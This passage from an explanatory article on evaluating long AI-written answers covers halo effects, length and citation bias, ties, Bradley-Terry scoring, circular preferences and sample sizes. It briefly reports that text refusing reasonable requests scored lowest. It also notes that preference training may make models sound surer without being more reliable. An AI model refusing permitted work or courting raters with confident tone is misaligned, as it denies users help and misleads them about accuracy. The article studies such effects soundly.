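In the worst case, they match on only 40. The conclusion about the systems is the same each time (system-level agreement), but agreement on single answers is poor. Averaging over many questions lets errors on individual answers cancel out.

Hwang and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement with Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings in which 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between the automatic scores and the experts' preferences was 0.40 for the six systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Elicit caused much of the disagreement about systems. It ranked second on the automatic scores but fifth with the experts, possibly because the researchers had changed its formatting to match the other reports. With so few systems, leaving out Elicit alone raised the system-level correlation to 0.70.

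A company choosing between two systems needs the judgements to pick the right winner over all questions, while a developer who wants to know why one answer failed, or who trains a model on individual verdicts, needs the verdict on each pair to be right. Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preferences only to compare systems. To check a measure of a particular criterion, they recommend asking people about that criterion directly.

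### When ties create the gap

The way researchers report ties can partly explain a big difference between the result on one criterion and the overall verdict. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, by Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), the revised answers got 60% on comprehensiveness but 84% overall. The breakdown by dataset, including HaluQuestQA, the researchers' own collection of questions from Reddit, shows how ties contribute to this gap.

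| Dataset | Revised answer more comprehensive | Tie on comprehensiveness | Revised answer better overall | Original better overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluQuestQA | 100% | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| ASQA | 18% | 82% | 60% | 40% |
| ELI5 | 62% | 38% | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 84% | 16% |

The revised answers won 60% of the verdicts on comprehensiveness and tied the other 40%, whereas the overall results contain no ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the revised answers score 80% on comprehensiveness, which removes most of the gap between that score and the overall one.

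The results for each dataset are more informative than the average. On ELI5, annotators preferred the revised answer every time, even in the 38% of cases where it was no more comprehensive, so other qualities must have decided their preference in those cases. On HaluQuestQA, they preferred the original answer in 8% of cases although it was always less comprehensive, so they didn't give completeness strict priority. The instructions told them to weigh all the good and bad points of each answer, which resembles a weighted sum where each annotator chooses the weights.

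If the revised answer won overall in all of the 18% of ASQA cases where it was more comprehensive, it won 51% of the remaining cases (42 of 82 percentage points), which is about what coin tosses would produce. The annotators' agreement score was only 0.02 for the overall verdict, compared with 0.86 for comprehensiveness. Sachdeva and colleagues think the ambiguous questions made it hard to choose. When two answers seem equally complete and judges have to pick a winner, the overall verdict may add mostly noise.

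### Whether to keep the overall question

One argument for dropping the overall question is that it hides how much weight judges give each criterion. If evaluators publish a verdict on each criterion, readers can apply their own weights. A hospital, for example, can count errors more heavily than a travel website does. Judges can also agree more closely on separate verdicts. Across the three datasets, Sachdeva and colleagues' annotators had an average agreement score of 0.83 on comprehensiveness and 0.31 on the overall verdict.

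The main argument for keeping an overall judgement is that a list of criteria may leave something out, as ASQA's left out correctness. Kamoda and colleagues consider an overall rating desirable for this reason, although they also propose a formula to calculate one. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a comparison of advice from people and AI systems, collected overall rankings as well as ratings of specific qualities because the ratings don't capture trade-offs between the qualities.

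Overall comparisons can also pick up small differences that ratings miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated both answers in a pair and then chose the better one. The strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Yet annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

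The most direct test of an overall choice against a sum of criteria is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including completeness, precision and depth of analysis. Fifty-one lawyers took part. For each task, a lawyer either chose between pairs of answers or scored each answer against a list of criteria that other legal experts had written for the task. The three levels gave the researchers an intended order that didn't depend on either way of judging.

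| | Overall choice between two answers | Sum of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead (ties count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The sum of the criterion scores did barely better than chance. One reason is that the two answers tied in about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion. The criteria often couldn't distinguish a good answer from an excellent one.

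However, the better answers also tended to be longer. The researchers reversed which answer was longer in 300 more pairs and had lawyers judge them. They estimated that about 66% of the overall choice's advantage over chance was associated with length. The overall figure of 66.9% is 16.9 percentage points above chance. Without the part linked to length, it would be about 6 points above chance, or around 56%. This is close to the 54.2% for the criteria, although length may have raised that figure too. The length effect is not all bias, since a thorough legal analysis often needs more words.

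The experiment also changed two things at once, because lawyers who made an overall choice saw two answers together, while those who used criteria scored one answer at a time. Asking which of two answers is more complete and which is more correct might work better than scoring them separately. Yang, Chen and colleagues don't recommend abandoning criteria, because an overall choice doesn't explain why one answer is better.

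On balance, the overall question is worth keeping alongside the separate ones. A judge who has already compared two answers on completeness and correctness needs little extra time to say which is better overall. The evaluator can then calculate an overall verdict from the criteria, compare it with the judge's own, and focus on the pairs where the two differ. If judges keep choosing answers that lose on every listed criterion, the list may lack something readers value, such as clarity or brevity. The judges may also be responding to something that shouldn't count, such as length for its own sake.

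## How one judgement distorts another

Like length, the halo effect can sway a judge. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely related than seemed plausible. The officers apparently formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every rating.

Judges are prone to the same mistake with long answers. A judge can see at a glance which of two answers is longer or sounds more confident, but may need an hour to find out which is more correct.

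### Telling a halo from a real correlation

Suppose judges prefer system X to system Y on fluency, completeness and correctness alike. The judges may have let one quality colour the others, or X may simply be better at all three. Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, list five reasons why ratings of different qualities go together. They had ratings of people in mind, but the reasons carry over to answers:

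| Reason | Example with long answers | Is it a distortion? |
|---|---|---|
| A common cause | A system that knows more writes answers that are both more complete and more correct | No |
| One quality affects another | An answer leaves out an exception, which makes its general rule false | No |
| Overlapping meanings | A judge takes "complete" to include "accurate" | Yes, but a clearer definition may fix it |
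| The judge's attitude | A judge likes the tone and assumes that the facts are right | Yes, this is the halo effect |
| The judge's rating habits | A judge gives everything high marks | Yes |

Comparing two answers side by side stops a judge's generosity from making the criteria look related, because a generous judge is generous to both answers. But a judge who tends to pick the left-hand answer will pick it on every criterion, which also makes the criteria look related. Shuffling the sides stops this bias from favouring either system, but doesn't remove the false correlation.

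A correlation alone can't show which of these reasons applies. To detect a halo effect, a researcher has to vary one quality and hold everything else fixed. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, did this by showing each of 118 students one of two interviews with the same lecturer, a Belgian with a strong accent, who came across as warm in one and cold in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Their ratings of his mannerisms and accent also differed between the two versions.

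He might really have looked different, for example by smiling more in the warm interview. To check, the researchers showed both versions to 34 other students with the sound off, and these students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in each. A silent video can't rule out a change in his accent, so the evidence is weaker for the accent ratings.

Most of the students denied that their liking for the man had affected the other ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. An evaluator therefore can't detect a halo by asking the judges.

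With long answers, the equivalent test is to write one answer in two styles and ask judges which version is more correct. The right verdict is a tie, provided both versions make the same claims. For example, "sugar may melt at room temperature" is a weaker claim than "sugar melts at room temperature", so a judge could reasonably find it less wrong.

### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used a design close to this one. In the first experiment, crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Other crowdworkers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

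Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Making factual errors or misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less. The crowdworkers who gave the overall scores weren't told to check facts, so they may have missed many of these errors rather than forgiven them.

The researchers also planted some texts that the same model had written for a different request. Such a text should do badly on relevance but is no more likely than any other to contain a factual error. The researchers explained this in the instructions and told crowdworkers to judge each kind of error separately, but the crowdworkers still marked the misplaced texts as less factual and more self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people decided early on that a text was bad and then expected to find errors in it.

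In the second experiment, the researchers varied the style by giving five models hidden instructions to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if they knew it well. They also used instructions to write in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 of the texts for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

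| Style requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No particular style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors in about three times as many cautious texts as assertive ones, but the researchers found errors in twice as many assertive texts as cautious ones. An evaluator who relied on the crowdworkers would have chosen the less correct style.

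Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because crowdworkers also missed repetition, which takes no special knowledge to spot. They found it in 1.2% of the assertive texts, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. For the cautious texts, the figures were much closer, at 2.3% and 4.2%.

The content wasn't fully fixed, however. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which is probably why they contained fewer errors. Longer texts also take more effort to check, so some of the missed errors may be due to length instead of tone. The sample was also small. It works out to about 60 texts per style, so the 24.6% and 12.5% represent roughly 14 and 6 texts. The crowdworkers' overconfidence in the assertive texts is too large to be explained by these problems alone, but its exact size is uncertain.

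Texts rated as more assertive also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may have raised the scores, or people may have perceived good texts as more assertive. If assertiveness raised the scores, training a model on people's preferences could make it sound surer without making it more reliable.

### Collecting the criteria together or separately

If one judgement affects the next, collecting them in separate tasks might help. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) tested this on three systems that turned structured data, such as a restaurant's name and price range, into sentences. Crowdworkers rated 100 outputs from each system on naturalness (whether a native speaker could have produced the output), informativeness (whether it gives all the useful information in the data) and overall quality.

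In one version of the test, crowdworkers rated all three criteria in the same task and could see the data. In the other, each criterion had its own task, and the researchers hid the data from people rating naturalness because they didn't need it.

The researchers tried three rating methods. The first was a six-point scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which a judge gives a text twice the score of a reference text if it seems twice as good. The third was their own method, RankME, which applies magnitude estimation to several texts at once so that judges also rank them.

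| Criteria | Rating method | Correlation when collected together | Correlation when collected separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | Six-point scale | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Naturalness and quality | Magnitude estimation | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| Naturalness and quality | RankME | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | Six-point scale | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Informativeness and quality | Magnitude estimation | 0.48 | 0.71 |
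| Informativeness and quality | RankME | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Collecting the ratings separately removed the correlation between naturalness and quality but strengthened the one between informativeness and quality. Novikova and colleagues suggest that informativeness and quality stayed closely related because people could see the data when rating both. If so, hiding the data may have mattered more than splitting the tasks. The researchers changed both at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

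A correlation of zero isn't necessarily right either. The question about quality asked people to consider fluency along with grammar and accuracy, so a more natural sentence should have scored at least slightly higher. Perhaps nearly all the sentences were natural enough, or people stopped thinking about fluency once they had the data to check.

Judges agreed more when the tasks were separate, which is the better evidence for separating them. With RankME, agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.68 on quality and from 0.11 to 0.42 on naturalness, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement would have fallen if separating the tasks had merely made the ratings noisier.

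Novikova and colleagues also asked people to mark whether a sentence left out information (a failure of completeness) or added something absent from the data (a failure of faithfulness). One system ranked first on missing information and another on added information, so a single rating for informativeness would have hidden this difference.

The three systems came from the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition whose organisers took the same approach when they evaluated all 21 systems. They collected ratings of quality and naturalness separately and showed raters the data only when they were judging quality, as *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes.

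### How closely the criteria are related in practice

People's ratings on different criteria usually differ enough to show that halos are not overwhelming. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) gathered existing human ratings for six tasks, including summarisation, dialogue and image captioning, and calculated the correlations between criteria. Most were between 0.3 and 0.5, or lower. The highest, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable a chatbot was, which are nearly the same thing. For image captions, the correlation between thoroughness and correctness, the closest equivalent to completeness and correctness, was 0.41.

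Sai and colleagues contrast these figures with one from machine translation, where an earlier study found a correlation of 0.69 between fluency and adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning). They see this high correlation as one reason translation researchers could use a single overall score, and argue that other tasks need several scores.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the 0.69 is a Pearson correlation and the others are Kendall's tau, which usually gives lower numbers for the same data. If both sets of ratings follow a normal distribution, the two are related by this formula:

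Pearson = sin(π × tau / 2)

A tau of 0.41 then corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.60. Ratings on a short scale don't follow the formula exactly, but thoroughness and correctness in captions may be almost as closely related as fluency and adequacy in translation.

Even at 0.60, one criterion accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other (0.60 squared is 0.36). An evaluator who drops correctness and relies on completeness would lose much information. But a moderate correlation doesn't rule out halo effects, because it might have been lower without them. Random mistakes also lower correlations, so careless judges can appear to distinguish between criteria. None of the six tasks was long-form question answering.

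Some judges hardly separate the criteria. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues, 2026), hundreds of crowdworkers rated summaries and translations on pairs of opposite adjectives, and the researchers grouped the pairs that people had used in similar ways. "Complete–incomplete" and "precise–vague" fell into the same group for both kinds of text. For summaries, that group also included "coherent–incoherent" and "logical–illogical".

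Judges in that study were told to assess the language and ignore the content as far as possible, so "complete" may have meant little more than "reads like a finished text". A judge of long answers who has no golden answer and doesn't know the subject can't easily assess the content either, and may rely on the same impression.

### Length and citations

Length is harder to deal with than tone, because longer answers are often more complete. A preference for them is a distortion only when the extra text contains nothing the reader needs. The padded answer in the earlier example was twice as long as the bold one but had the same seven key points, so a judge who calls it more complete is responding to its length.

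In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied length and citations in about 12,000 votes. Members of the public put their own questions to two anonymous systems that could search the web, then chose the better response. The researchers fitted a model that predicts the winner from differences between the responses. A positive coefficient means that having more of a feature is associated with winning.

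| Difference between the responses | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length, all questions | 0.334 |
| Length, questions asking for a simple fact | 0.156 |
| Number of sources cited | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 |
| Citations that are irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |

In a logistic model, a coefficient of 0.334 for length means that an answer with a one-unit advantage in length has a 58% chance of winning if the two answers are otherwise evenly matched (1 / (1 + e^−0.334) = 0.58). The same advantage in number of sources gives a 55% chance.

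The last two rows are the most worrying. An irrelevant citation helped a response almost as much as one that supported the claim, which suggests people noticed the citations but rarely opened them. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

However, a language model labelled the citations as relevant or irrelevant, and only for about 800 conversations. If it often mislabelled them, the two coefficients would look more alike than they should. Miroyan and colleagues also stress that their results are correlations. Systems that cite more may be better in other ways, and people voted on the whole response, not on its correctness.

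Researchers who judge answers in science seem to respond differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and 169 more from a smaller collection by PhD-level judges. The judges in both collections could access the cited sources. In the larger collection, more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation, while a more diverse set of sources raised it by 1.8 points.

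This looks like the opposite of the *Search Arena* result, but the two studies measured different things. Hou and colleagues defined diversity so that it depends on how evenly an answer spreads its citations over its sources:

diversity = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of the citations that go to one source. An answer that cites four sources once each has a diversity of 2, and so does an answer that cites each of them three times. The 3.5-point penalty applies when diversity stays the same, so it mostly shows that researchers dislike repeated citations. Miroyan and colleagues counted the sources, and adding a new source usually raises diversity, so both groups of judges may like more sources.

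The results for length also differ. In the larger collection, length had no significant effect once Hou and colleagues controlled for citations and how much content was unique to each answer. In the smaller one, answers gained 21.4 points for each standard deviation of extra length. That collection compared only two models, so the effect may come from some other difference between them. Because the effect of length varies, a correction worked out in one study may not suit another.

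### Remedies and their costs

**Judging each criterion in a separate session** looks promising from the *RankME* results, although they don't show how much of the benefit came from hiding the data. Judges also have to read everything again in each session. At seven minutes a comparison, as in *LFQA-E*, 300 pairs take 35 hours, and three sessions could take up to 105. A judge who comes back to the same pair may also remember which answer they liked.

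In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, by Popp, Keck and colleagues, five people compared eight short texts in all 28 possible pairs on ten qualities. They took 61 minutes on average, or about 13 seconds per verdict. Three of the five found the process tedious, and some participants skimmed. Someone who skims will depend even more on tone and length, so asking for more verdicts could make halos worse.

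Hiding what a judge doesn't need takes less work. People can judge fluency without seeing the question or the golden answer. It is difficult to hide the prose from someone checking facts, since they have to read the answer to check it. An evaluator could rewrite both answers as plain lists of claims, but this takes time and may introduce errors. It would also be worth testing whether judges find more errors in such lists.

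Putting the correctness question first takes almost no extra work. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of how hospitals assess nurses, cites a study by Kim in which the order of the criteria influenced the halo effect. That setting is quite different from comparing long answers, where there seems to be no direct test of question order.

Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers who had looked for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other crowdworkers' scores did. They conclude that looking for errors primed people to count them. But the first group both marked the errors and gave the scores, so a halo effect could have produced the same result.

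Asking about correctness first can't prevent an impression that the judge forms while reading. It may also distort the judgement of completeness, if finding an error makes the judge harsher. An evaluator can test whether the order matters by giving half the judges the questions in the opposite order and comparing the two groups' verdicts on correctness.

**Different people can judge different criteria.** If one person judges fluency and another judges correctness, the first person's opinion can't influence the second's. Hosking and colleagues partly did this by barring people from doing more than one kind of task. This approach requires more judges, and the evaluator can no longer see how one person weighs the criteria against each other.

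It also leaves any bias that the judges share. The tone of assertive texts seems to have affected the crowdworkers who missed errors in them, even though a separate group rated assertiveness. For the same reason, good agreement between judges doesn't rule out a halo effect. The nursing review describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent assessors agreed well but still showed halo effects, even though the scale described concrete behaviour for each rating.

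When two people judge every criterion, we can apply a test that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in *Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Two judges' verdicts on the same criterion should correlate more strongly than one judge's verdicts on two different criteria. Suppose the two judges' completeness verdicts correlate at 0.5, but each judge's own completeness and correctness verdicts correlate at 0.7. The verdicts then depend more on who is judging than on what they are judging, which is a strong sign of a halo. If one judge's completeness verdicts correlate at 0.3 with the other's correctness verdicts, much of the 0.7 probably comes from the judges rather than the answers.

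An evaluator can control for length by comparing only answers of similar length, giving both systems a word limit, or adjusting for length afterwards, as Hou and colleagues did. Each method can remove real differences along with the bias. If system X usually writes twice as much as system Y, the matched pairs will contain X's shortest answers and Y's longest, which may not be typical of either. A word limit tests how well the systems write to a limit, but users will see answers written without one. A statistical adjustment keeps all the pairs, but it can't separate padding from useful detail unless somebody has measured the content.

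Yang, Chen and colleagues took a better approach by adding 300 pairs of legal answers with the lengths reversed. The extra pairs show how much length affects the verdicts without discarding any of the original verdicts.

A smaller version of the same idea would suit most evaluations. Among 300 ordinary pairs, the evaluator could include 30 in which both answers make identical claims but differ in tone, length or number of citations. If judges keep rating the confident version as more correct or the padded one as more complete, the evaluator knows which verdicts on the ordinary pairs to distrust.

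## Turning comparisons into scores

The simplest way to turn trusted verdicts into a score for each system is to calculate its win rate, but this depends on which opponents the system happened to face. *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order* (Lopez, 2012) gives an example with four systems, where A always beats the other three, B always beats C and D, and C always beats D.

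| System | Opponents | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B three times, C once, D twice | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| B | A three times, C once, D once | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| C | A once, B once, D twice | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| D | A twice, B once, C twice | 0 of 5 | 0% |

B is better than C but has a lower win rate, because it met A three times and C met A only once.

One remedy is to calculate a system's win rate against each opponent separately and then average the results. B gets (0 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 67% and C gets (0 + 0 + 100) / 3 = 33%, which puts them in the right order. Koehn (2012) tested this in *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns*, using simulated contests between 15 systems with randomly chosen opponents. With 10,000 comparisons, the ordinary win rate put 13.2% of pairs in the wrong order and the averaged one 13.1%. Every system meets much the same mix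 of opponents over thousands of comparisons, but may not over 45, as in ASQA.

An evaluator can also prevent the problem by comparing every pair of systems on the same questions, as *Long-Span Question-Answering* (2024) did with an automatic judge. Using one fixed opponent requires fewer comparisons but makes the scores depend on that opponent's peculiarities. The effect on the ranking may be small. When a language model judged 20 systems in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the ranking from all 190 pairs had a correlation of 0.964 with a ranking from human votes, compared with 0.950 for the ranking from a fixed opponent.

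### The Bradley-Terry model

If the opponents were uneven, the usual solution is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a strength, s, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A system with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. As *Language Model Council* (2024) explains, the model can also estimate how often one system would beat another when the two have never been compared directly.

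Suppose X beats Y in 32 of 40 comparisons, Y beats Z in 12 of 20, and X and Z never meet. X's odds against Y are 32 to 8, so X must be four times as strong as Y. Y's odds against Z are 12 to 8, so Y must be 1.5 times as strong as Z. Strengths of 12 for X, 3 for Y and 2 for Z fit both results, as would any others in the same ratio. The model predicts that X would beat Z in 12 / (12 + 2) = 86% of comparisons. It also ranks Y above Z, although Y's overall win rate is lower (33% against Z's 40%).

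Public leaderboards often convert the strengths to a scale borrowed from chess. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) explains that a gap of 400 points on this scale means odds of ten to one. X would be 241 points ahead of Y. A system that wins 55% of the time against another is only 35 points ahead.

Now suppose the evaluator also compares X with Z, and X wins 14 of 20 comparisons. That is 70% instead of the predicted 86%, and no three strengths can match all three results. The usual method is to choose the strengths that make the observed results most probable, which here are about 3.2 for X, 1 for Y and 0.9 for Z.

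| Result | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| X beats Y | 80% | 76% |
| Y beats Z | 60% | 52% |
| X beats Z | 70% | 78% |

The fitted strengths always reproduce each system's total wins (46, 20 and 14 here), but not necessarily its record against each opponent. Y's lead over Z has almost disappeared because Z did better than expected against X.

The model gives two systems with the same schedule and the same number of wins the same strength, whichever opponents they beat. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) describes it as giving more credit for a win against a strong opponent, but strictly the credit is for having met strong opponents. If every pair of systems meets equally often, the model puts them in the same order as the win rate does, so the win rate is enough for a ranking.

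*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares responses from two anonymous systems. The model worked less well for closely related systems. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 comparisons without a tie, but their results against other systems implied only 60.3%. If the model predicted a 70% win rate between two versions of the same system, the actual rate would be about 76% on average.

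According to the explanation Bakshi and colleagues take from research on choice, near-copies share most of their qualities, so people compare them on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. It matters more to a developer who wants to know how much a new version improves on the old one. That developer should compare the two directly rather than estimate the improvement from their scores.

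### A ranking for each criterion

An evaluator can fit the model to the verdicts on each criterion, such as correctness or completeness, to get a separate ranking for each. In *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, Gienapp, Stein and colleagues used 41,859 comparisons to score 1,271 arguments separately on logical, rhetorical, dialectical and overall quality.

Sometimes different criteria produce nearly the same ranking. In *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), people compared texts on how interesting, sensible and human they seemed, and the correlations between the three rankings were between 0.92 and 0.97.

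However, strengths on different criteria don't share a scale. If judges nearly always agree on which answer is more fluent but often disagree on which is more correct, the gaps in strength will be larger for fluency. An evaluator who added up the strengths would give fluency extra weight only because it is easier to judge.

### How three rankings can form a circle

Counting how many criteria each system wins avoids that problem but creates another. Suppose three systems rank as follows:

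| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
| Fluency | C | A | B |

System A beats system B on correctness and fluency, B beats C on correctness and completeness, and C beats A on completeness and fluency. Each winner leads on two of the three criteria, so the majority verdicts form a cycle.

Any ranking contradicts at least one of these verdicts. The order A, B, C, for example, puts A above C although C beats A. A developer who relied on majority verdicts could replace C with B, B with A and A with C, and each change would look like an improvement. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't reveal the problem. If each pair is compared equally often, all three systems have the same number of wins, so the model gives them equal strengths and predicts that either system is equally likely to win any comparison.

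The same thing can happen with three judges instead of three criteria. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that three people can produce a circular preference as a group even when each person's ranking is consistent, which is known as the Condorcet paradox.

A weighted score avoids circles because it gives each system one number, and numbers can't go round in a circle. Suppose the systems have these scores out of 100:

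| System | Correctness | Completeness | Fluency | Sum, equal weights | Sum, correctness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 85 | 235 | 325 |
| B | 80 | 90 | 70 | 240 | 320 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 90 | 220 | 280 |

A weighted score requires the evaluator to know how much better one system is than the other, not just which is better, and to choose the weights. With equal weights, B wins even though A beats it on two criteria, but doubling the weight of correctness makes A the winner.

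Putting the criteria in a strict order of priority also prevents circles and needs only the rankings. If correctness comes first, the order is A, B, C, regardless of the other two rankings.

Treating small differences in correctness as ties softens the rule, but it can make the results circular again. Suppose systems A, B and C score 90, 87 and 84 for correctness, their order for completeness is the reverse, and the evaluator ignores differences in correctness of less than five points. B then beats A on completeness, and C beats B in the same way, but A beats C on correctness because they differ by six points. To avoid this, the evaluator could sort the systems into fixed bands for correctness before comparing them, though two nearly equal systems may then fall into different bands.

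### Circular preferences in practice

A judge who gives only an overall verdict can also prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The mathematician Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that such cycles are to be expected when people's preferences rest on many criteria. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) describes an annotator who prefers the first sentence to the second and the second to the third for their grammar, but the third to the first for its fluency. A judge may therefore be less consistent when asked about "overall quality" than about a single criterion.

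To measure consistency, researchers take three texts that judges have compared in all three pairs and check whether the verdicts are transitive, meaning that they fit a single order. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (Hui and Berberich, 2021) reports this check for web documents. At least three crowdworkers judged each pair, choosing which document was more relevant to a search. Their combined verdicts were transitive for 96% of triples when they had to pick a winner, but for only 75% when they could declare a tie.

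These figures look better than they are, because random verdicts are often transitive too. If judges have to pick a winner, there are eight possible sets of verdicts on three texts, and only two of them are circular, so coin tosses would be transitive 75% of the time. With ties allowed, Amidei calculates that chance alone gives 48%. Correcting for chance in the same way as kappa gives

- (0.96 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.84 without ties
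- (0.75 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.52 with ties

The verdicts were more consistent when workers had to choose. Most failures of transitivity involved at least two ties, and 98% of triples with no ties were transitive.

Arguments resemble long answers more than web documents do. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, had five crowdworkers judge each of 16,927 pairs of short arguments from online debates. They added the verdicts one by one to a ranking for each topic and dropped any that would create a cycle. After leaving out ties and the least reliable verdicts, they dropped an average of 35 of roughly 400 pairs per topic, or about 9%.

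Circles are more common in comparisons between whole systems. Lopez examined 25 translation contests in which people ranked the systems' output, and found that only nine had no circles. In a French-to-English contest with 24 systems, even the best possible ranking contradicted 61 judgements. But each pair of systems was compared only about 28 times on average, and many of the contradictions depended on a single vote. With so few comparisons, some weaker systems will beat stronger ones by luck, which is enough to create circles.

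Larger samples support this explanation. Bakshi and colleagues report that models which allow for circular preferences predicted new Chatbot Arena votes hardly any better than models which don't. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) re-examined more than 20 studies of supposedly circular choices by people and animals and concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence for them. For long answers, the available rates come from language models acting as judges. Jahan and colleagues found circular preferences in 4.7% of GPT-4o's triples and 15.3% of Gemini 2.5's.

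An evaluator who finds a circle should therefore suspect chance first. If the circle persists with more comparisons, the separate verdicts on correctness, completeness and fluency may show its cause.

### How many comparisons are enough

The standard error of a win rate is the typical distance between the observed rate and the one that an unlimited number of comparisons would give:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

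Here p is the win rate and n is the number of independent comparisons. Each source had 45 comparisons in ASQA, so for a win rate near 50% the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 45) = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. Counting ties as half a win makes it a little smaller. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so an observed 50% is compatible with a true win rate from 35% to 65%.

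JPR@1 and T5-O-1 differ by 3.3 points in overall impression, which is less than half a standard error. But the 33-point difference between T5-O-1 and the person who had only the question is far too large to be due to chance.

To plan a study, an evaluator should work out how many comparisons it would take to detect a difference worth knowing about. The usual aim is a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance that a real difference will be statistically significant at the 5% level. For two systems compared directly, without ties, the approximate numbers are:

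| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Detecting a 55% win rate with 90% power takes about 1,050 comparisons. With only 45, the chance of detecting it is about 10%. The 800 pairs in *Command A* were just about enough to detect a difference of this size.

Ranking several systems takes far more comparisons. In one of Koehn's simulations with six systems, about 2,000 comparisons were enough to distinguish half of the 15 pairs, but distinguishing 90% took about 45,000. Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. Comparing six systems on three criteria takes 45 tests, and even if all the systems were equally good, about two tests would be significant at the 5% level. Lopez raises the same problem with a set of more than 2,000 published tests, of which at least 20 would probably be wrong.

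### Several judgements of the same question

All these calculations assume that the comparisons are independent, but three judges' verdicts on the same two answers are not. If system X is good at answering questions about volcanoes, all three judges will probably prefer its answer to such a question. Their combined verdicts make us more certain which system won that question, but not how X would do on other questions.

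A standard formula shows how much this matters:

effective number = total judgements / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of judgements per question and r is the correlation between judgements of the same question. Suppose three judges each compare two systems on 100 questions, and r is 0.5. The 300 judgements are equivalent to 300 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 150 independent ones, so the standard error is 4.1 points instead of the 2.9 expected from 300 independent judgements. Even with a thousand judges per question, the effective number could not exceed 200. An evaluator who can collect 300 judgements and wants to know which system is better should usually have 300 questions judged once each, apart from a few repeats to measure agreement.

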